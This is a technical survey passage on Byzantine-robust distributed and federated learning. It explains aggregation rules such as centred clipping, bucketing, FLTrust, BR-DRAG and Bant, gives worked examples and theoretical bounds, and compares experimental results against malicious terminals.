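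The server needs no record of individual terminals for this, since each honest upload already summarises the terminal's past gradients. However, older gradients were computed on older models, so a large β is safe only if the model changes slowly. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore make 1 − β proportional to the step size. Both shrink as the planned number of rounds T grows, which brings the honest uploads closer together and reduces the unavoidable error from one round of robust aggregation.

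Their server combines the uploads by centred clipping. It starts from a reference point v, normally the aggregate of the previous round, and moves it by the average difference between the uploads and v, after shortening any difference longer than a radius τ:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

One adversary can thus move the result by at most τ/n in each step. With a starting point of 1 and a radius of 0.5, one step on the seven uploads 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 10 and 10 gives 1.15, compared with the reliable mean of 1.01. If the two adversaries copy the lowest reliable upload instead, every upload is within the radius of the starting point, so the result is the plain average, 0.92. An honest upload far from the starting point still counts, but has a smaller effect, so the rule does not ignore rare classes the way the medians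 did on the unbalanced digits.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests. It holds only when adversaries make up at most 10 per cent of terminals, and its bound on the expected squared error tends to 4000δρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two reliable uploads. For δ = 0.1, this allows an error of 20ρ. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023), which adapts the analysis to uploads that are not random, keeps the 10 per cent limit and a constant of the same size.

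Momentum also works with other aggregation rules, as long as their squared error is at most a constant times δρ². For smooth losses, convex or not, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

and tends to zero, so the floor under memoryless methods disappears. With 100 terminals and δ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is 0.11 instead of the 0.01 it would be without adversaries, so training takes about 11 times as many rounds for the same bound. The corresponding sum for ByzantineSGD has δ² in place of δ and only doubles. Part of that difference comes from the noise assumption. Karimireddy and colleagues require only a bounded variance, which permits occasional extreme gradients, and adversaries can imitate those. The guarantee is also about the gradient, so for a neural network it promises convergence to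 a stationary point and not a low loss. A more elaborate form of momentum, which corrects for the age of the gradients, improves the dependence on T from T^{−1/2} to T^{−2/3}.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 25 terminals, each using 32 samples per round. Five terminals (20 per cent) were adversaries in most tests, and 11 (44 per cent) in the test of reversed gradients from *Fall of Empires*. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Centred clipping with momentum was the best combination in almost all cases, and under both of the 2019 attacks it performed nearly as well as training without adversaries. Both shares of adversaries were well above the 10 per cent that the theorem covers, so the rule does better in practice than its proof guarantees. However, the attacks predated the defence, and an attacker who knew of it might find a more effective attack.

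El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had independently observed in experiments that momentum can help, but had not proved it. In 2022, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* used the same division of work as a general framework, with the terminals computing momentum and the server averaging it robustly.

Both kinds of defence require more of the reliable terminals than the 2017 rules did. A terminal must take part under the same identity each time, and often enough for its record or momentum to be informative. Its data must also come from the same distribution as the other terminals' data. Averaging over rounds reduces noise because noise changes sign from one round to the next, but the gradient of a terminal with unusual data differs from the others in much the same way every round. Such a terminal looks like an adversary with a steady bias, both in ByzantineSGD's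 totals and in its own momentum.

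## 2018 to 2026: reliable terminals with different data

Data on different phones seldom follows the same distribution, since one owner may write in Finnish and another in Spanish. From 2018 onwards, researchers studied how good a model the server can still reach with such terminals. In general, it cannot reach the best model, and the gap depends on how much the reliable terminals' data differs.

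### Three terminals and one adversary

Suppose n = 3 and f = 1, and the three terminals behave as if their losses were ½w², ½(w−1)² and ½(w−2)². They upload the gradients w, w−1 and w−2. The average loss of the reliable terminals is lowest at w = 0.5 if the third terminal is the adversary, and at w = 1.5 if the first is. The server receives the same uploads in both cases, in every round, so any model it chooses is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Choosing w = 1 limits the error to 0.5 in both, which is an excess loss of 0.125.

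The earlier symmetry example needed five adversaries among ten terminals, but a minority is enough here because the reliable terminals' uploads differ from one another. The adversary behaves like a reliable terminal with different data, so the server cannot identify it from its uploads or from a record of past rounds.

### When exact recovery is possible

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, identified the condition under which the server can find the exact optimum. They call it 2f-redundancy. Let L_i be the true loss of terminal i, whether or not that terminal later turns out to be an adversary. For every group S of n − f terminals, and every subgroup Ŝ of S with at least n − 2f members, the condition requires

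$$\arg\min_w \sum_{i\in \hat S} L_i(w) = \arg\min_w \sum_{i\in S} L_i(w)$$

so the smaller group must have the same best models as the larger one.

This suffices because the server could find the correct model by search if it had the whole loss function of every terminal, even if some of those functions were false. It would look for a group of n − f terminals in which every subgroup of n − 2f has the same best model. The reliable terminals form such a group, so the search would succeed. Any group that passes has at least n − 2f reliable members, and their best model is the correct one. The search is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that exact recovery is possible.

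With three terminals and one adversary, n − 2f is 1, so each terminal's own data must determine the common best model. With ten terminals and two adversaries, the combined data of any six terminals must determine it. The terminals may still hold different data. For example, each might measure, without noise, a different linear relation between two parameters. One relation leaves a line of possible models, but all the lines cross at the same point, so any two relations determine the model.

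The exact condition does not hold under noise, so *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) allows the best models of the two groups to differ by up to ε. The server can then come within 2ε of the optimum, but in general it cannot guarantee a distance below ε.

### RSA

*RSA*, which dates from 2018, accepts a gap and limits how hard each adversary can pull. Every terminal keeps its own model w_i and uploads that instead of a gradient, while the server keeps a model w_0. Leaving out an optional regularisation term, the reliable terminals and the server together minimise

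$$\sum_{i\in R}\Big(L_i(w_i)+\lambda\,\|w_i-w_0\|_1\Big)$$

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The penalty λ pulls the terminals' models towards the server's. In each round the server moves every coordinate of w_0 by a fixed amount, proportional to λ, towards each terminal's value. As with the geometric median, only the direction of the difference counts, so a huge upload pulls no harder than a moderate one.

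In an example with ten terminals, four have the loss ½(w−1)², four have ½(w−3)², and two are adversaries that always upload a huge number. The best model for the reliable terminals is w = 2. Without the adversaries, RSA finds this model exactly for any λ of at least 1, which is the size of each reliable terminal's gradient there. With the adversaries, the server settles at 2.75 for λ = 0.5, 2.33 for λ = 4/3 and 4.5 for λ = 10.

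A small λ ties the reliable terminals only weakly to the server. The server then finds roughly the median of their separate models, which the adversaries shift towards 3. A large λ gives the adversaries more influence. Even the best λ leaves an error of 0.33. *RSA* proves a result of the same form for strongly convex losses. Its method is exact if λ is above a threshold and there are no adversaries. Adversaries cause an error that grows with λ and with their number.

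### Copying an honest terminal

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) devised the mimic attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Every adversary copies the upload of the same reliable terminal, which gives that terminal's data too much weight without the use of false vectors.

Suppose five reliable terminals upload 0, another five upload 1, and two adversaries copy a 1. The reliable mean is 0.5. The plain average of all twelve uploads is 0.58, but their median is 1, which does not reflect the five reliable terminals that uploaded 0. Under this attack, the median is much farther from the reliable mean than the plain average, which it was meant to improve on.

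Their remedy, bucketing, averages the uploads in small random groups before applying a robust rule. With groups of two, the twelve uploads above become six numbers, many of them the average of a 0 and a 1. The median of the six is 0.5 in 85 per cent of the groupings and 0.75 in the rest.

Averaging inputs in groups brings the honest ones closer together, but each adversary can spoil a whole group. If a rule can withstand adversaries in up to half of its inputs, groups of two reduce that limit to a quarter of the terminals. Wang, Sheng and colleagues observed this loss in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), using MNIST with 20 terminals and half the data sorted by digit. The adversaries sent magnified reversed gradients. With bucketing, the rules failed against more than four adversaries, whereas without it they tolerated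 at least six.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) replaced random groups with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each upload with the average of the n − f uploads closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example, each 1 becomes 0.7 (the average of seven 1s and three 0s) and each 0 becomes 0.5. The median is then 0.7, which reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.2. If the two adversaries upload the value 10 instead, every reliable upload becomes 0.5, and so does the median.

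The rules that Wang and colleagues combined with mixing failed when more than 80 per cent of the data was sorted by digit and 30 per cent of the terminals were adversaries. They attribute the failure to adversaries' uploads appearing among the nearest neighbours of reliable terminals' uploads.

### The robustness coefficient κ

*Fixing by Mixing* also introduced a common measure for comparing aggregation rules when terminals differ. Let S be any group of n − f uploads and x̄_S its mean. A rule A is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible uploads x_1, …, x_n and every such group,

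$$\|A(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

The server cannot identify the reliable group, so the condition must hold for every group. The right-hand side is κ times the group's variance, so κ is an upper limit on the ratio of squared error to variance over all cases. In the mimic example, the variance of the reliable uploads and the median's squared error are both 0.25, which gives a ratio of 1. Mixing lowers the ratio to 0.16.

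No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f terminals upload 0 and f upload 1. If the terminals that uploaded 0 are the reliable ones, their variance is zero and the rule must return 0. But the reliable terminals could also be the f that uploaded 1 and n − 2f of those that uploaded 0. Their mean is then f/(n − f) and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so the squared error of returning 0 is f/(n − 2f) times the variance. With ten terminals, two of them adversaries, the bound is 1/3.

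The median's coefficient stays of order 1 however few adversaries there are, because the median can ignore a minority of honest terminals even when nobody attacks. The trimmed mean's coefficient is of order f/n, provided that f/n is bounded away from one half. Nearest-neighbour mixing changes κ to the order of (f/n)(κ + 1), which brings several rules within a constant factor of the minimum. Because of that constant, according to Wang and colleagues, mixing is guaranteed to improve κ only if the share of adversaries is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which never exceeds one ninth.

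### Differences that grow with the gradient

To draw conclusions about the trained model from κ, one must assume a limit on how much the reliable gradients differ. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, like most others at the time, assumed that the variance of these gradients is at most a constant G² at every model w. They showed that the excess loss then cannot in general be below the order of (f/n)G²/μ, where μ is the smallest curvature of the reliable loss.

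Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* that such a constant often doesn't exist. Let two reliable terminals fit a line through the origin by least squares, one with the loss ½w² and the other with data that does not depend on w. Their gradients are w and 0, with a variance of w²/4, which grows without limit. They therefore use a weaker condition, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity:

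$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\|\nabla L_i(w)-\nabla L_R(w)\|^2 \le G^2+B^2\,\|\nabla L_R(w)\|^2 \quad\text{for all } w$$

The two terminals satisfy it with G = 0 and B = 1, because their average gradient is w/2.

Roughly, G measures how much the terminals disagree at the best model, and B measures how much their disagreement grows away from it. If every local loss is convex, the condition holds with

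$$G^2=\frac{2}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\|\nabla L_i(w^*)\|^2,\qquad B^2=\frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1$$

where w* is the best model and L_max is the greatest curvature of any local loss. These values are safe but can be pessimistic. For losses of the form ½(w−c_i)², the formula gives B = 1, although the variance of the gradients is the same everywhere and B = 0 is enough.

### The breakdown point

The main theorem in *Robust Distributed Learning* concerns strongly convex reliable losses with G > 0. An algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

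$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

The first condition gives the breakdown point, the share of adversaries at which no algorithm can guarantee anything. It is 1/2 only if B = 0. At B = 2 it falls to 1/6, so two adversaries among ten terminals exceed it. For the same two adversaries among ten, the last factor in the second condition rises from 1/3 at B = 0 to 1/2 at B = 1.

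The proof extends the argument about three terminals, this time with losses of different steepness. It divides the terminals into three groups.

| Number of terminals | Loss |
|---|---|
| f | (α/2)‖w − z‖² |
| n − 2f | (1/2K)‖w‖² |
| f | (α/2)‖w‖² |

In one scenario, the last group consists of adversaries and the best model lies between 0 and z. In the other, the first group consists of adversaries and the best model is 0. The server cannot distinguish the scenarios, so in one of them its model is off by at least half the distance between the two optima. It remains to choose α, K and z to make this distance as large as the limits G and B allow.

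For n = 10, f = 2 and μ = G = B = 1, the proof uses α = 2, K = 1.5 and z = √2 ≈ 1.41. The two optima are 0 and 0.71. A model halfway between them has an excess loss of 0.0625 in both scenarios, which is exactly the limit in the theorem.

The same ten terminals show why the guarantee fails at B = 2. Suppose the middle six have almost flat losses, with K = 2,400, and the first two have steep losses, with α = 4 and z = 10. In the first scenario, the two steep losses almost entirely determine the optimum for the eight reliable terminals. The two adversaries have equally steep losses centred at 0, so the server has no way to distinguish the reliable pair from the adversarial pair. The optima in the two scenarios are about 0 and 10, so the excess loss is about 12.5 in at least one of them. With K = 240,000 and z = 100, it is about 1,250, still with G = 1. Flattening the six losses further can make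 the error arbitrarily large.

This vote also explains the formula. If only f of the n − f reliable terminals have a noticeable gradient, and those f gradients are equal, the variance of the reliable gradients is (n − 2f)/f times the square of their average. The limit B² allows this when B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently when f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). The breakdown point falls because the adversaries only need to match the number of reliable terminals whose data matters most.

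### How close gradient descent comes

*Robust Distributed Learning* also gives an upper bound for ordinary gradient descent with a robust rule. The reliable terminals upload exact gradients, and the step size is 1/L, where L is the greatest curvature of the reliable loss. If κB² < 1, then after T rounds

$$L_R(w_T)-\min_w L_R(w)\ \le\ \frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}+e^{-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-\kappa B^2)T}\,\big(L_R(w_0)-\min_w L_R(w)\big)$$

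This needs only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which is weaker than strong convexity and requires the squared gradient to be at least 2μ times the excess loss. For general non-convex losses, the theorem instead bounds the average squared gradient, and the bound includes a term, κG²/(1 − κB²), that does not vanish.

The second term in the formula above shrinks toward zero with more rounds, but the first does not. For the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the first term is four times the lower limit, and the condition κB² < 1 becomes exactly f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The example of the three terminals reaches the upper limit set by the first term, which is 0.125 when G² = 0.25 and κ = 1, the same as the excess loss found earlier.

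No known rule achieves that κ, however. Rules with nearest-neighbour mixing have an error of the right order, but their proofs cover a smaller share of adversaries than the breakdown point allows. The factor 1 − κB² also slows training. With κ = 1/3 and B = 1, the bound requires 1.5 times as many rounds as with B = 0. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can avoid this slowdown.

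Their experiments tested extreme differences between the terminals' data. In one, ten reliable terminals each held images of a single MNIST digit, and between one and nine adversaries reversed their gradients. The model was logistic regression, and the server combined nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations consistently failed when more than a quarter of all terminals were adversaries, which here meant at least four adversaries.

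The formula would give a breakdown point of one quarter for B² = 2, but the experiment does not establish that reaching this point caused the failure. These rules do not attain the smallest κ, so they may have failed while the problem was still solvable.

A second experiment, on least-squares regression, had 20 reliable terminals with one data point each and up to 19 adversaries using four kinds of attack. The measured error rose with the share of adversaries, much as the bound did. When that share was above one quarter, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it gave no useful guarantee.

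### How large κ is for known rules

A smaller proven value of κ gives a tighter bound. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, observe that a rule that satisfies (f, κ)-robustness with κ = 5 also satisfies it with κ = 50, so the definition does not give each rule a unique κ. They define κ* as the smallest valid κ, which is the worst-case ratio of squared error to variance. The ratio in any single example is therefore a lower bound on κ*, while a proof that covers all cases gives an upper bound.

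They apply this to Multi-Krum, which averages the uploads with the lowest Krum scores. Their scores use n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than in 2017. They present their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. This is true for robustness measured by κ, but the earlier *Supplementary proofs* had already shown that Multi-Krum has a weak form of the older, angle-based resilience.

When Multi-Krum averages n − f uploads, their upper bound is

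$$\kappa^*\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$$

If there are few adversaries, averaging fewer than about 17 per cent of the uploads gives no better guarantee than Krum.

The lower bound, 4f/(n − 2f) for n > 3f, comes from a simple arrangement of uploads. Of ten terminals, two reliable ones upload −1, six reliable ones upload 0, and two adversaries upload slightly less than 1. The adversaries' uploads are slightly closer to 0 than the uploads of −1 are, so Multi-Krum keeps the adversaries' uploads and discards those at −1. It returns about 0.25, while the reliable mean is −0.25.

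The table gives the ranges that must contain κ* for 100 terminals, calculated from Bareilles and colleagues' formulas and the formulas listed by Wang and colleagues.

| Rule | 10 adversaries | 30 adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible value | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 to 0.84 | 0.75 to 7.9 |
| Centred clipping, ideal radius | 0.125 to 1.0 | 0.75 to 14.4 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging n − f | 0.5 to 2.6 | 3.0 to 7.8 |
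| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 0.125 to 5.1 | 0.75 to 12.3 |
| Krum | 1.2 to 6.6 | 2.3 to 10.2 |

Multi-Krum has a better upper bound than Krum, but their ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust. When there are hardly any adversaries, Multi-Krum is almost a plain average and its true coefficient should be close to zero, but its upper bound stays close to 1. The trimmed mean has the best guarantee in the table for few adversaries.

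### The bias of centred clipping

Wang and colleagues studied centred clipping, which shortens large differences between the uploads and a reference point, then moves the point by the average difference. They proved it equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which is quadratic for short distances and linear for long ones. A distant upload therefore still has a limited influence on the result, and when several adversaries shift it in the same direction, the result is biased even if the server starts from the true mean.

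For example, if four reliable terminals upload 0, another four upload 2, and two adversaries upload 10, the mean of the reliable uploads is 1. With the clipping radius that the theory recommends, centred clipping starts at 1, moves to 1.4 in the first step and settles at 1.58.

Their alternative uses a truncated quadratic loss, which stops growing beyond a radius τ. Each step gives full weight to uploads within τ of the reference point and ignores the rest. In the example, the two uploads of 10 are outside the radius, so the result stays at 1.

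This removes the bias that distant uploads cause, but no rule can remove every bias. If the adversaries upload 3.88 and the server starts from the plain average of all ten uploads, every upload is within the radius and the truncated rule also stays at 1.58. The squared error is then a third of the variance, and a third is the smallest possible κ for ten terminals and two adversaries. The new rule has the same proven coefficient as centred clipping. Both proofs use a radius that depends on the reliable mean and variance, which the server has to estimate from medians.

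Their experimental results are consistent with this. The table shows test accuracy (%) on MNIST with seven adversaries among 20 terminals and half the data sorted by digit.

| Attack | Median | Centred clipping (Huber form) | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flipping | 83.6 | 9.8 | 95.4 |
| Magnified reversal | 57.8 | 81.5 | 96.5 |
| A little is enough | 91.9 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| Mimic | 92.1 | 96.0 | 94.1 |

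The new rule's worst result was far better than the other rules' worst results. Centred clipping did better than the new rule against the last two attacks, whose uploads resemble honest ones. Wang and colleagues also enlarged the reversal attack to make its uploads outliers, which favours a rule that discards outliers.

### Learning the weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object to another habit of robust rules. After discarding suspects, a server usually gives the remaining terminals equal weight, and some kinds of data may then be under-represented. They make the weights a_i part of the optimisation:

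$$\min_{w,\,a}\ \sum_{i=1}^n a_i L_i(w),\qquad \sum_i a_i=1,\quad 0\le a_i\le t,\quad \text{at most } s \text{ weights nonzero}$$

Each round requires two exchanges. The server first collects gradients and computes a tentative model with the old weights. The terminals then return their losses and gradients at the tentative model. The server raises the weights of terminals whose gradients point in the same direction as the weighted average and lowers those of terminals that report a high loss. It keeps the s largest weights, adjusts them to meet the other constraints, and takes the actual step. In a run on MNIST in which adversaries inverted their gradients, the adversaries' weights stayed low and the reliable terminals' weights soon stabilized.

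Parsa and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the optimum of their cost function, the weighted sum above. Its minimum can differ from that of the reliable loss. Suppose two reliable terminals have the losses ½w² and ½(w−1)², and one adversary copies the second. With s = 2 and t = ½, the server must choose two terminals and weight them equally. The second terminal and its copy both have zero loss at w = 1, so choosing them reduces the weighted sum to zero there. The reliable loss at that point is 0.25, twice its minimum of 0.125 at w = 0.5.

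The method also relies on losses that the terminals report themselves. An adversary that falsely reports a low loss gains weight, up to the cap t.

### Claims that the gap disappears

An optimality gap of zero is possible only under assumptions that rule out the three-terminal example. ByzantineSGD and the momentum methods assume that all reliable terminals have the same distribution, and DRACO copies the data. Redundancy is a weaker requirement that also rules out the example.

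A best model shared by all the reliable terminals would allow G = 0, but it is not enough. If the six nearly flat losses in the vote of two against two were completely flat, the model 10 would be a best model for every reliable terminal, but the adversaries could still make 0 look equally good. Redundancy fails here because the flat losses of those six terminals do not determine any model. The limit on B excludes this case.

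Two papers from September 2026 offer explanations of where G and B come from. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson et al., 2026) assumes that each reliable terminal's data follows a noisy linear model with true parameters θ_i, and that every terminal draws τ fresh samples in each round. The variance of the reliable gradients then has three parts.

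- One part depends on the differences between the true parameters θ_i. It is the same throughout training.
- Another comes from noise in the data and shrinks in proportion to 1/τ.
- The last comes from chance differences between the terminals' batches. It grows with the distance between the current model and the true ones, so it is large early in training and fades as the model improves.

The last part corresponds to B², and it too shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. Toso and colleagues conclude that with enough fresh samples, the condition κB² < 1 no longer restricts the aggregation rule. They extend this result to some nonlinear models.

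This does not contradict the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²), because Toso and colleagues assume that the input features have the same covariance, the identity matrix, on every terminal. Every reliable loss then has the same curvature, so the mix of flat and steep losses that lowers the breakdown point cannot occur, and B is zero with unlimited data.

Each terminal may also need a large number of samples in every round. The required number, τ, contains the factor (R² + 1)², where R is the greatest length of a feature vector. With d features and an identity covariance, R² is at least d, so this factor exceeds 10,000 for 100 features.

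The gap does not vanish either. The average squared gradient has a term proportional to κΓ, where Γ is the average squared distance between the reliable terminals' true parameters θ_i. More samples and more rounds reduce the other terms, but this one becomes zero only if all the θ_i are equal.

The other paper, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), does remove that term, by changing what the terminals learn. It splits the model into a representation that all terminals share and a personal linear layer, the head, that converts the representation into a prediction. In each round, every reliable terminal fits its own head on one batch of data. It then computes the gradient of the shared part on a second batch and uploads a momentum of these gradients. The server combines only the shared part, with any rule whose κ is small enough.

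Their bound on the gradient of the representation has no term for lasting differences between terminals. Apart from terms that shrink as the number of rounds increases, it contains only sampling noise, which falls as each terminal's batches grow.

This is possible because the analysis assumes realisability, meaning that one representation, with the right head for each terminal, fits all the reliable terminals' data up to noise. At that representation, the reliable terminals' gradients are all zero on average, so G is zero. The analysis also assumes that the terminals find their best heads exactly in each round, and that together they are diverse enough to determine the representation.

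In the three-terminal example, the whole model could be the head. Each reliable terminal would then learn its own centre and reach a loss of zero, which no single model could do for all of them, and the adversary would have nothing to influence. But the server would have no common model to give to a new terminal without data. In less extreme cases, the terminals share a representation. If a reliable terminal's data does not fit it, that terminal's gradient remains nonzero at the best shared representation, and the lasting error proportional to κG² returns.

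## 2019 to 2026: how far the server can be trusted and what it may see

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that the server has no data of its own, follows the protocol and can read every upload. Later work drops each of these assumptions. With trustworthy data, the server can withstand attacks even when most terminals are adversarial. Convergence and optimality are harder to achieve when the server may lie or cannot read individual uploads.

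### Scoring uploads on trusted data

When five terminals favour w = 2 and five favour w = 12, a server needs data to choose between them. With a few samples known to be genuine, it can test which uploads lower the loss on those samples. *Zeno* (Xie et al., 2019) uses this idea in rounds of three steps.

1. The server draws a small sample of trusted data. The average loss on it is the trial loss f̂.
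2. It gives each upload the score f̂(w) − f̂(w − γg_i) − ρ‖g_i‖². The difference measures how much the upload alone would lower the trial loss, and the last term penalises long uploads.
3. It averages the n − b uploads with the highest scores, where b is the largest number of adversaries it expects.

In the earlier example with the loss ½(w−2)², a reliable upload of −2 takes the model from 0 to 0.2 and lowers the trial loss from 2 to 1.62. An adversary's upload of −40 takes the model to 4, where the loss is again 2, so its score is zero even before the penalty. These scores would be the same if eight of the ten terminals were adversaries, but the server would then have to average only two uploads, so it would need a good estimate of b.

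*Bant* reports an error in Zeno's convergence proof. The proof treats the trial loss at the new model as an unbiased estimate of the true loss, but the server has already used the same sample to choose the uploads that led to that model, so the estimate tends to be too low.

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares update directions instead of losses. The server trains briefly on its trusted samples, called the root dataset, to obtain its own update r. For each terminal's update g_i, it computes the cosine x_i of the angle between g_i and r. The trust score is x_i, or zero if x_i is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of r and takes the average weighted by trust score.

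Every update with a positive score points less than 90° away from r, so the average does too, however many adversaries there are. *Bant* nevertheless says that FLTrust relies on an honest majority, while Liu, Shan and colleagues say in *LiD-FL* that it does not. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority to keep the average within 90° of r, but a majority of adversaries can still turn it far from r. Suppose two reliable updates each have a cosine of 0.9 with r, and eight adversaries all send the same update with a cosine of 0.28. The adversaries reduce the average's component along r from 0.9 to 0.56 of r's length and add a perpendicular component of 0.53.

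### BR-DRAG

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object that FLTrust discards reliable terminals whose unusual data gives them a negative cosine. Their method, BR-DRAG, keeps every update but turns it towards r:

$$v_i=(1-\lambda_i)\frac{\|r\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i+\lambda_i\, r,\qquad \lambda_i=c\,(1-x_i)$$

The server then averages the v_i. In the experiments, c was 0.5, for which the formula gives the following values, in units of the length of r.

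| Cosine x_i | FLTrust's trust score | BR-DRAG, component along r | BR-DRAG, sideways component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The component along r is (1 + x_i²)/2, which is at least one half. Further algebra shows that each v_i lies within 49° of r, so their average does too, even if every terminal is an adversary. This is why BR-DRAG has no limit on the share of adversaries. It also means that the terminals can only adjust a direction the server has already chosen. An exactly reversed update becomes r itself, so it gives the server no new information.

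The convergence theorem covers non-convex losses and data that differ between terminals. In its simplest case, however, c depends on the share of adversaries and the average direction of their updates, neither of which the server knows. The other case has an error term that is proportional to the noise variance and does not shrink with the step size, yet Xiao and colleagues claim the usual rate of 1/√T for this case. Both cases bound the gradient, not the excess loss.

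In the experiments, the server selected ten of 40 terminals in each round and held 3,000 trusted images. With 30 per cent adversaries that reversed their updates, BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points more accurate than FLTrust in two tests on CIFAR-10. It also kept converging with 60 per cent adversaries, where methods based on the geometric median deteriorated badly. However, the list of baselines gives a formula for FLTrust that does not rescale the updates to the length of r. If the code follows that formula, BR-DRAG was compared with a weaker version of FLTrust.

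CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, so 40 terminals hold at most 1,500 each on average, half as many as the server's 3,000. None of the four baselines trains a model on the server's images alone, although that is the obvious comparison.

### Bant and the five hospitals

*Bant* uses Zeno's trial loss but weights the uploads instead of choosing n − b of them. The server computes how much each upload would lower the trial loss, counts negative values as zero, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to one. It mixes these with the weights from the previous round so that a reliable terminal does not lose its influence because of one unlucky mini-batch. Finally, it applies only the uploads that lower the trial loss in the current round.

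A variant, AutoBant, searches for the combination of weights that minimises the trial loss after the step. Another, SimBant, weights each terminal by how closely its updated model's predictions match those of a model the server updated itself.

The theory requires only one reliable terminal in each round, and the set of adversaries may change. For AutoBant, which covers non-convex losses, the bound on the average squared gradient contains two terms that remain after any number of rounds:

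$$3\delta_1 + 2\zeta(N)$$

Here δ₁ bounds how much any reliable terminal's gradient differs from the overall gradient, and ζ(N), which is of order 1/N up to logarithmic factors, is the error from having only N trial samples. Neither term depends on the number of adversaries, but with the best robust rules the lasting error κG² disappears as the share of adversaries goes to zero. A server that relies on trusted data therefore has a guarantee against a majority of adversaries, but a weaker one than those rules give when there are few or no adversaries.

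The experiments include electrocardiograms from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The server's trial data consisted of 100 recordings from a separate public collection. The table gives the F1 score for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A perfect detector scores 1, and missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

| Method | No attack | False labels, 3 of 5 hospitals | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Reversed mean, 4 of 5 | A little is enough, 2 of 5 |
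|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Bant and SimBant never fell below 0.67, even with a single reliable hospital, while every older method collapsed under at least two attacks. AutoBant has the better theorem but scored only 0.28 against false labels. *Bant* attributes AutoBant's weaker results to the small weights it still gives adversaries, but offers this explanation only for two other attacks. The attacks were all standard, and no adversary tried to lower the trial loss while damaging the model in other ways.

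### When the trusted data is unrepresentative

Suppose the reliable terminals have the loss ½(w−2)², but the server's trial data has the loss ½(w−3)². Without adversaries, training with Bant's rule converges to 2, where the reliable gradients vanish. An adversary can then upload a small negative number, which moves the model towards 3 and lowers the trial loss. Once the model is above 2, the reliable terminals' uploads would move it back towards 2 and raise the trial loss, so the server ignores them. The model converges to 3, which minimizes the trial loss but leaves an excess reliable loss of ½.

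Xiao and colleagues measured this effect by removing three classes of images from the root dataset. The accuracy of BR-DRAG fell but remained above that of FLTrust with a complete root dataset. They give the dataset as CIFAR-100 in the text but CIFAR-10 in the caption. Removing three classes is a severe distortion if there are ten but a mild one if there are 100, so it is unclear how much the result shows. When they instead corrupted 5 per cent of the root samples, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with clean samples.

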